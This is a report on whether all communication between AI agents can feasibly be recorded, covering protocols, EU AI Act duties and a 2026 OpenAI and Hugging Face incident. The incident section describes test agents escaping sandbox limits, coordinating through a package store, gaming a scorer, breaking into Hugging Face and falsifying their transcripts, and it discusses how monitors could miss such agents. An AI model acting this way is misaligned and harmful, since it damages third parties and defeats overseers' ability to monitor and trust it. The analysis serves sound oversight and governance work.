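# Recording all communication between AI agents: feasibility and costs

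## What agent traffic is and what recording all of it would mean

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using software tools, with little supervision. Agents increasingly send requests, data and instructions to other agents and to online services, usually without a person reading along. Some researchers, standards authors and lawmakers want companies to record these exchanges so that investigators can find out what an agent did and who is responsible. Proposals range from brief records of an agent's riskiest actions to complete copies of every message.

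Companies are adopting agents faster than they are learning to supervise them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them. Research on agent records is also new. The 90 core studies reviewed in the paper all date from 2024 or later.

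### One booking, six messages

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's agent for a flight from Boston to Lisbon under $600. The company rents the underlying model from an AI company and runs the agent with a program called a harness. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, the harness passes the request to the tool and adds the answer to the text the model receives for its next step. The harness also usually records what the agent did.

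The agent first asks the airline's agent for a fare. It then has a helper agent, started by the same harness, check the baggage rules. Finally, it calls a payment company's tool. Each exchange has a request and a reply, and these six messages make up the booking's agent traffic. Agent traffic is everything one agent sends to another agent, a tool or an online service, and everything that comes back.

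| Message | Sender and receiver | Who could record its full text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fare request: route, dates, price limit | Travel agent to airline's agent | Travel company, model provider, airline |
| 2. Fare offer | Airline's agent to travel agent | Travel company, model provider, airline |
| 3. Subtask: check the baggage rules | Travel agent to helper | Travel company, model provider |
| 4. Helper's answer | Helper to travel agent | Travel company, model provider |
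| 5. Payment request: amount, card reference | Travel agent to payment tool | Travel company, model provider, payment company |
| 6. Payment confirmation | Payment tool to travel agent | Travel company, model provider, payment company |

The model provider appears in every row because the harness sends it the conversation so far at each step. The provider doesn't see anything the harness handles without the model, such as a card number the harness fills in itself.

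The airline and the payment company can each act as a second writer, a party other than the harness that keeps its own record of the same exchange. If the travel company altered its copy of the fare request, the airline's copy would reveal the change. For the subtask, the harness's log is the only evidence of what the travel agent told its helper, unless the model provider also keeps a record.

The travel company cannot record some of the traffic. To find a fare, the airline's agent may query a database or consult other agents of its own, and only the airline's side can record those exchanges.

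### The two common protocols

Agents and tools built by different companies need a shared message format. Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, connects independent agents to each other. Since August 2026 both have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body with more than 250 members, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). In the booking, the payment would use MCP and the fare request would use A2A. The subtask might use neither, because a harness can pass text between its own agents in any way its developers choose.

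The current version of MCP is dated July 28, 2026, and the next is scheduled for March 30, 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To make a tool call, the client, which is part of the harness, first requests a list of tools from the server, with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The messages are short, structured text, so they are easy to copy.

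The operator decides whether to copy them. The last line of the security advice in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is that clients "should" log tool usage for audit purposes. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The line doesn't specify a format or a retention period, which is how long someone must or may keep a record.

MCP has a feature named Logging, but it is meant for diagnostic notes that a server sends to the client, for example that a database connection has failed. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids credentials and personal information in these notes, so they can't serve as a copy of a traveller's booking. The July version deprecated the feature, which means that new software should not adopt it. The maintainers argued in Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate roots, sampling and logging* that mature logging tools outside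 the protocol did the job better and that the feature added complexity for little value. Developers can switch to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, MCP itself has no replacement.

The July version removed sessions, so a log of tool calls no longer shows that two calls belong to the same booking unless the operator attaches a shared identifier. Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a documented convention for doing this in its list of changes. A draft extension for files, which the project's blog described in November 2026, would also limit what the log shows. A large file would go straight to its destination, and the tool call would carry only details such as the file's type and size. The log would show that an agent had saved a PDF, but not the PDF's contents.

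A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026, and by April more than 150 organisations supported the standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). That version still appears to be current, because MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list 1.0.0 as the supported version for a November 2 release.

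*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four building blocks. An agent card is a file in which an agent's operator publishes what the agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". A message carries text, data or files, and an artifact is what the task produces. The airline's agent could open a task for the fare request and deliver the offer as an artifact, or reply with a single message without creating a task.

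A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. The travel agent receives the airline agent's card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the airline agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The travel company's record therefore lacks the airline's fare search, and even a perfect log at one end would omit the other agent's internal work.

The A2A project's own guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, recommends detailed logging on both the client and the server, with task identifiers in each log. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional add-on that returns a structured trace of the steps an agent took. In practice, the records can be incomplete. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare warns that the default task store is in memory, so a restart erases it unless the operator connects a database. Builders also complain that one request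 may pass from A2A to an agent that makes MCP calls through a gateway, with separate monitoring tools at every layer. Operators can join those records afterwards by matching task identifiers, but only if every party logged them.

### What a recorder can see

A message's content is the information it carries, and its metadata is the record of who sent it to whom, when, and how large it was. In the fare request, the content includes the route, the dates and the price limit. The metadata is that the travel company's server sent two kilobytes to the airline's server at 14:02.

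Metadata takes far less space than messages and exposes less, though it can still expose a good deal. A series of calls to a cancer clinic's booking agent suggests a diagnosis even if nobody reads the messages. Current technical practice leans towards metadata. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the server's address and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), but make recording the messages opt-in.

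What a recorder can capture depends on where it is placed. In endpoint recording, the sender or receiver records the message, which they see unencrypted. In network recording, a third party on the path between them records it. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction in the research on agent logs. Some systems capture events from inside the agent's software, with direct access to its state. Others intercept traffic at a boundary such as a gateway, which requires no change to the agent but captures only what crosses that boundary.

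The usefulness of the network position depends on the type of encryption. Encryption in transit protects a message between one server and the next, but the operator of each server can read it on arrival. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating parties can read the message, not the service carrying it. Suppose the travel company sends all its agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that checks and forwards requests. With encryption in transit alone, the gateway decrypts the fare request, can copy it, and encrypts it again for the airline. If the harness and the airline used end-to-end encryption, the gateway could record only metadata.

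The July version of MCP lets gateways sort traffic without opening the message body. Requests sent over the web must now give the tool's name in a header, a labelled line ahead of the body, and a tool's developer can choose to have some arguments copied there too. Because intermediaries can read the headers, the specification advises developers to keep passwords and personal data out of them. An internet carrier outside the gateway still cannot read any of this, since encryption in transit covers the headers as well.

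### From capturing to disclosing

The word "logging" is used for four steps that can happen separately. Capturing means copying a message as it passes, and storing means keeping that copy. Reading means having a person or a program examine the message. Disclosing means giving it to someone else, such as a regulator, a court or a customer. A company can read traffic as it passes and store nothing, or store ten years of traffic that nobody reads. These two arrangements differ greatly in privacy risk and cost.

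*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed version of the proposal to record what agents do. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them, and it assesses three ways to get that information.

Agent identifiers show that an agent is involved in an exchange, and possibly which one. For a request to an online service, the identifier could be a simple header. It could also point to information about the agent's user, developer, permissions and safety tests. The payment company in the example could refuse requests that lack an identifier, or use identifiers to trace a fraudulent payment back to the travel company.

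Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens and intervening when something looks wrong. It requires no stored logs, much as a chat filter can delete an abusive message without archiving the conversation. Chan and colleagues noted that some cloud companies already offered business customers a no-logging option combined with live checks for abuse, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. However, real-time monitoring can detect only problems that are recognisable on the spot, such as a breached spending limit. Price-fixing among several agents might be detectable only by combining information about all of them.

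Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs for use after something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues expected the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, to be able to see how a tool changed the agent's overall behaviour, and the tool's provider to be able to see what agents do to the tool. Some harms surface slowly, so logs may have to be kept after the agents they describe have stopped running, and investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents that continued each other's work. Helper agents are a particular difficulty because in 2024 there was no method for determining when an agent had created one.

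Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption, and they raised serious objections themselves. If agents run a person's errands, a record of the agents is close to a record of the person. It may even be easier to collect, because much of the traffic passes through a few deployers, and a government or a deployer could abuse that concentration. They therefore wanted more data collected for riskier activities, and wanted anyone consulting the records to see only the detail they needed for a legitimate purpose. That could mean statistics only, records without names, or named records on request and for a compelling reason.

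They also worried about concentrated power. People can download a model and run an agent themselves, outside any deployer's logs. These agents are the hardest to record, and recording them would require the most intrusive system. A regulator could have the companies that rent out computing power monitor their customers, or have online services turn away agents without approved identifiers. But a handful of companies dominate rented computing, and monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Turning away unapproved agents would push users towards approved deployers, even ones with invasive logging.

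### How much a mandate could demand

A legal duty to record can vary in which exchanges it covers and how much detail it requires. A narrow duty might apply only to high-risk uses, as the logging duty in the European Union's AI Act does. Chan and colleagues mentioned scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and businesses above a certain size. The widest duty would apply to every exchange of every agent. A duty could require metadata, a summary, a sample of messages or the full content of all of them.

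For the Lisbon booking, a narrow metadata rule might require only one line, showing that the travel company's agent called the payment tool at 14:07. A broader rule might require the full payment request and reply, plus metadata for the other messages. A rule covering everything would require the full text of all six messages and of any exchanges between the airline's agent and its own tools. Lawmakers would also have to decide who creates the record, how long it is kept and who may read it.

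*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents, unlike human agents, can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Governments and companies have faced versions of this problem with telephone calls, brokers' messages and stock market orders. The same four questions apply to those older systems and to agents.

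1. What did the record cover? A log of approved channels can miss the others, and in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents used a channel nobody had planned.
2. Could anyone trust it? The harness usually writes the log of its own agent, so the answer depends on second writers and on seals, cryptographic checks that show whether anyone has changed a log since it was written.
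3. What did it cost, counting the people and programs needed to read the record as well as the storage?
4. What harm did it do to privacy and security? A complete archive of agent traffic would hold travel plans, payment details and business secrets in one place, and a thief who got in could read them as easily as an auditor.

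## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: agents using a channel nobody had planned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. They got around both restrictions and organised the attack by leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. No person directed them, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until July 20, a week after it ended.

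Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both rely largely on records that OpenAI's systems had been making all along.

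### A message board in a software store

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. The set includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents stuck on a task rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more they looked for ways around it.

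Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a package store it hosted internally. All the agents shared the store, and as METR understood it, Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to hide one user's activity from another. An agent with permission to install packages could also leave something in the store for others to find.

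On July 8, one agent posted a request for help with a task it could not solve. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

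The agents assigned each other tasks and started joint projects to fool the program that would score them. One of those projects led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, where they looked for clues about how the scoring worked. They ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

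OpenAI's technical report sets out a series of signs that came before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response |
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent doing both |
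| June 27 | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network, which set off a security alert | Responders linked the scan to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4 to 6 | Heavy agent activity knocked out Artifactory | The security team found signs of a break-in, blocked the route and rebuilt the store, which cleared the board |
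| July 7 to 8 | Agents set up a new board | OpenAI had restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents found Hugging Face credentials and attacked the company | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 to 17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 to 20 | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

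The June 27 decision is the hardest to blame on missing records. Two weeks before the attack, the responders already had the alert, had traced it to the right test and had identified the message board. They would have learned little more from extra logging. They needed a rule for when unauthorized communication between agents is serious enough to stop a test, and OpenAI has since started to write one.

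Information also did not reach the right people inside the company. The leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not understand that a message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. They therefore treated the outage as a break-in through a software flaw. They closed that flaw, told Artifactory's developer about it and let the tests resume. Agents were posting again about a day later.

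OpenAI made the connection partly by accident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to the technical report, OpenAI's responders had found the credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside account.

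Hugging Face and OpenAI each had their own record of the intrusion. For several days each company held half of the evidence, which became useful only once staff compared the two records. A common identifier for agents, which Chan and colleagues had proposed in 2024, might have shortened that delay, but these agents were using stolen credentials and could easily have left an identifier off.

### Hugging Face's side of the record

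Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents had attacked. The company had first noticed the intrusion through a language model that separates real signals from daily noise in its security alerts. It then had AI agents analyse its log of more than 17,000 events recording the attacker's actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this took hours, where the usual methods would have taken days.

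Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models. They refused because the log was full of attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Anyone auditing agent logs could run into the same two problems. The auditor's model may refuse to analyze the log, and sending the log to an outside provider creates another copy of any secrets in it.

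Hugging Face learned from the 17,000 events what the attacker had done, but not who it was or what it wanted. The disclosure describes "an autonomous agent framework" but does not identify the model that powered it. OpenAI's records contained the agents' reasons, because they included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI had software to check such reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests.

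### Six days and $400,000 to read the evidence

METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was for two. Their two main sources were a copy of the part of Artifactory that held the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. The copy contained about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the board, mostly pieces of larger files.

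Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English). The three investigators could not read even one of them properly in the time they had, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, traced messages to the agents that wrote them and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The team ran twelve such searches over the full set. To make this possible, OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

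METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a company's models), or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits free of charge. The estimate excludes the investigators' pay, the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed and the work of assembling the data. The investigation was also unusually thorough, with repeated passes over the same material, so the figure is a poor guide to the price of a routine check. Still, reading transcripts can quickly come to cost far more than storing them, since these would fit on an ordinary laptop.

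The AI analysis was unreliable despite the money spent on it. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often did not begin with the most important findings.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

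GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that it could detect such lies. An auditor could reduce the risk of undetected lies by using a model from another company, though Hugging Face's experience suggests that the other company's filters might block the work. METR thought a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

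### Missing and altered records

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for terms connected with the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address. During the second visit, METR tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 attack messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

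For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from those days that mentioned the board's location. It found 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI analysts found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that it now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest had disappeared when sandboxes reset or transcripts broke off early.

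METR could measure the gap because it had two records of the same messages, one in the store and one in the transcripts. With the transcripts alone, it would have had no way to tell that the first set left out most of the attack. A regulator who receives only logs selected by the company would have the same problem. The larger set changed METR's understanding a great deal. For example, METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had altered their own transcripts.

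The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which most logs include. They gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times quickly enough. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. In tests, the method's typical error was about 12 seconds, but one estimate was about nine hours out, so investigators would want more accurate times to establish which agent acted first.

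In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent had made the record misrepresent what happened. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. It also found agents trying to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but no case where they succeeded.

The agents started tampering with their transcripts because they expected someone or something to read them, which counts against the hope that recording will keep agents honest. They had already worked out how to produce the flags they needed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. So they tried to make the transcripts look legitimate. In fact, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about altering their transcripts always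 aimed to fool the automatic scorer, never human readers.

OpenAI's account of this differs from METR's. OpenAI's technical report describes attempts to tamper with outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and it had taken those transcripts to be the authentic record. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but neither report explains this. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

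The copy of the message board may have been altered before OpenAI made it on July 20, because agents had by then gained administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board in any important way, since it saw several attempts to edit or delete messages and none that worked. But it could not check this because it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made.

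### The terms of the investigation

Outsiders had been asking for more openness since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident while the company was still investigating. Critics wanted to know, among other things, how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others in the industry to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences.

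The August reports answer the question about the agents' reasoning at length, but they don't go as far as Delangue wanted. The investigators had access to unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and their private report included more than a hundred word-for-word excerpts of reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty. OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. METR wrote that, except where its report notes otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions.

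OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. That excluded most of the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the message boards that agents had used in training since May. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI had responded. As a result, most of what the public knows about the warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI.

METR took no payment, but it said that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledged that this had influenced some of its decisions while drafting and editing, but stood by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to see the logs would have less reason to worry about being invited back. No such inspector was involved here, and OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit twice and handing over data that exposed the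 gaps in its first selection.

### Why a list of channels is not enough

If a law had required OpenAI to record every message that its agents sent each other through channels built for that purpose, the logs would have contained none of the 70,000 messages and files on the board. OpenAI has such a channel, a collaboration tool that lets an agent hand parts of a task to helpers, but the board was not part of it. A log of A2A traffic between independent agents would also have missed the board's contents.

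A wider rule, covering everything an agent sends to any tool, would have worked much better, because leaving a note in Artifactory was an ordinary action and the transcripts captured most of these actions. It would still have missed some messages, because some agents left programs running in the background that posted to the board automatically. METR traced one message to such a program, which had posted it hours after the last entry in the agent's transcript.

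The wider log would not have labelled the notes as messages either. In a transcript, a write to Artifactory looks like any other request to a package store. OpenAI assembled the larger set of transcripts by searching for the board's location, which worked only because people already knew it. An auditor reading the logs on July 9 without that knowledge would have had to notice that requests to a package store contained questions and answers.

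Adding Artifactory to the list of recorded channels would have helped with this incident, but the agents had many other ways to communicate. The first board of the July tests appeared in a different part of Artifactory about five hours before the main one. Agents also shared files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. When OpenAI shut the system down on July 20, it disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that agents had used for messages. METR's search for other channels missed one method, which turned up by chance in a search for deleted messages.

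The main board probably carried most of the traffic. OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through Artifactory, and METR thinks that channels outside Artifactory carried only a small share. The investigators were lucky that the agents found it useful to gather in one place and made little effort to hide it from people. Agents that wanted to avoid a known recorder could spread their notes over many places.

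Agents could communicate through almost any shared place where one can write and another can read, such as a folder, a comment on a web page or a calendar entry. They don't have to run at the same time. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. METR also points to reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the problem is not limited to one model or package store.

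A recording rule therefore has to cover whatever agents can write to, which depends on how well a company isolates them. Better isolation leaves fewer shared places to record. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and is narrowing their access to other networks. Those steps do more to make the traffic recordable than any longer list of channels would.

### OpenAI's case for monitoring

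OpenAI argues that the protections on its customers' agents, which the test agents lacked, would have caught the behaviour. Its evidence about the filters on its public products is weaker than the rest. The filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as dangerous because the test consists of hacking, so this is little evidence that they would notice agents passing notes during harmless work. The agent that left the first note in May was doing harmless work, looking for a missing file.

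OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead, on transcripts from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested, which might well have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the system would have revealed the message board, because it reviews actions that need special permissions, and the agents could post with the minimal permissions they had for installing software. In a separate experiment, the standard instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that result holds elsewhere, these measures would prevent far more harm than a log could, but they would not show what agents are doing.

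OpenAI says that the current version of its software for checking agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim has some support, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding a hidden channel and acting outside their task. But OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what to look for. In its review of past runs, it had tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

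An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received one two weeks before the attack and let the run continue. Under its new procedure, staff must respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI now also requires reasoning checks in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

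This kind of monitoring needs access to the agent's reasoning, which normally only the company running the model can see. Hugging Face, the affected company, could see only the actions.

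## The European Union's AI Act and its duty to keep logs

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to keep automatic logs of AI systems in certain sensitive uses, such as hiring. The logging rules don't mention messages between agents, and they don't cover many ordinary agents, including those that shop or book flights. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

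### What the three articles require

The logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and fall under the Act's Annex I. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider follow the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

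Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. A company that only rents out the underlying model is therefore not automatically the provider of an agent built on it.

Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each company must keep only the logs under its control. It must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

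Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

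None of the three articles requires a seal or a second writer, so they would allow a company to rely on a log that its own harness writes and its own staff can edit.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system and act on what they find. If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. OpenAI's on-call staff had no comparable rule when they let the ExploitGym test continue on June 27. The Act wouldn't have given them one, because testing agents' hacking skills inside a company is not an Annex III use.

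### When the duties start

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. The new dates apply to Articles 12, 19 and 26, because Article 12 is in Section 2 and Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* places Article 19 in Section 3, which also contains Article 26.

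Commentators probably disagree partly because some of them wrote before the amendments passed. For example, agentliability-eu.pages.dev warned that the old date would stand unless the EU published the amendments before August 2, and advised companies to prepare for both outcomes. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU published them on July 24 and that they took effect on July 27. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, also describes the postponement as settled.

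Lawmakers explained the delay by saying that technical standards, official guidance and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time, so companies would have had to comply at high cost without knowing exactly how.

Some systems may never have to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the starting date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

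This exemption is hard to apply to agents, which change often. In 2028, a company might replace the underlying model in its recruitment agent or give the agent a new tool. The amendments don't specify whether either counts as a significant change of design, so two companies with similar products could reach different conclusions about whether they must keep logs.

### Applying the law to three agents

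Suppose a software company sells an agent that screens job applicants, and an employer uses it. Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, as quoted in Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*. They are included because they may perpetuate discrimination, for example against women, people with disabilities or certain age groups, according to the Act's preamble, which DATUREX reproduces. The law will therefore cover the screening agent, with the software company as provider and the employer as deployer.

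The Act makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. To use it, the provider must document its assessment before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see it. The provider of an agent that ranks or rejects applicants would have a weak case for the exception.

A shopping agent normally falls outside the logging rules, because shopping is not an Annex III purpose. The Lisbon booking also falls outside them, so the Act would not require anyone to log any of its six messages. A customer who runs a shopping agent for personal use is not a deployer, because the definition excludes non-professional activity. The logging rules could apply if the seller's agent also decided whether customers qualified for credit.

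The third agent is a helper that reads CVs for the screening agent and sends back summaries. Whether the helper is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which its provider sets in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

| How the screening company gets the helper | Is the helper high-risk? | Whose logs the Act would require |
|---|---|---|
| Builds it into the screening product | Yes, as part of that product | The product's, covering both agents |
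| Rents another company's general document reader | Probably not | The screening agent's only |
| Rents another company's tool for assessing candidates | Yes, unless the exception applies | Both agents' |

The general document reader could do the same work on the same CVs as the specialised tool, but its maker would have no duty to keep a log. If the screening agent's log were wrong, there might be no other record to compare it with.

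A contract could fill some of that gap. Article 25(4) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Under the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to fines. The screening company could use the agreement to secure the helper's logs, but the article doesn't specifically require that.

### Whether "events" include the wording of messages

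Suppose the helper's summary calls an applicant unreliable because of a two-year employment gap, which was in fact parental leave, and the screening agent rejects the application. A metadata log might show that the helper returned two kilobytes at 10:14, but nobody could discover the discrimination from that.

The Act doesn't define "events", but there is a good argument that the wording of this summary belongs in the log. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks, and here the risk lies in the words. The summary also fits the Act's definition of input data, which is data on the basis of which a system produces an output (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). In its guidance for engineers, the appliedAI Institute recommends logging each inference (each time a model produces an output), partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Identifying those inputs is hard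 without keeping them or having some way to recover them.

However, the Act expressly requires logs of remote biometric identification to include input data, and then only when a search led to a match. This requirement would hardly be needed if "events" already included every input to every high-risk system. Article 12 also requires only as much traceability as is appropriate to the system's purpose.

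The Act most plausibly requires a provider to record a message's wording when the provider could not otherwise identify a serious risk. For the screening agent, that would probably include the helper's summaries and the instructions it received, but not a routine request for a free interview slot. Until a regulator or court decides the point, a provider could still reasonably argue that it may record less.

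Article 12 doesn't list channels, so it could in principle cover notes that agents leave in a shared folder, as the OpenAI agents did in their package store. But the provider decides which events are relevant, and it is unlikely to include those on a channel it doesn't know about.

### Two companies and their logs

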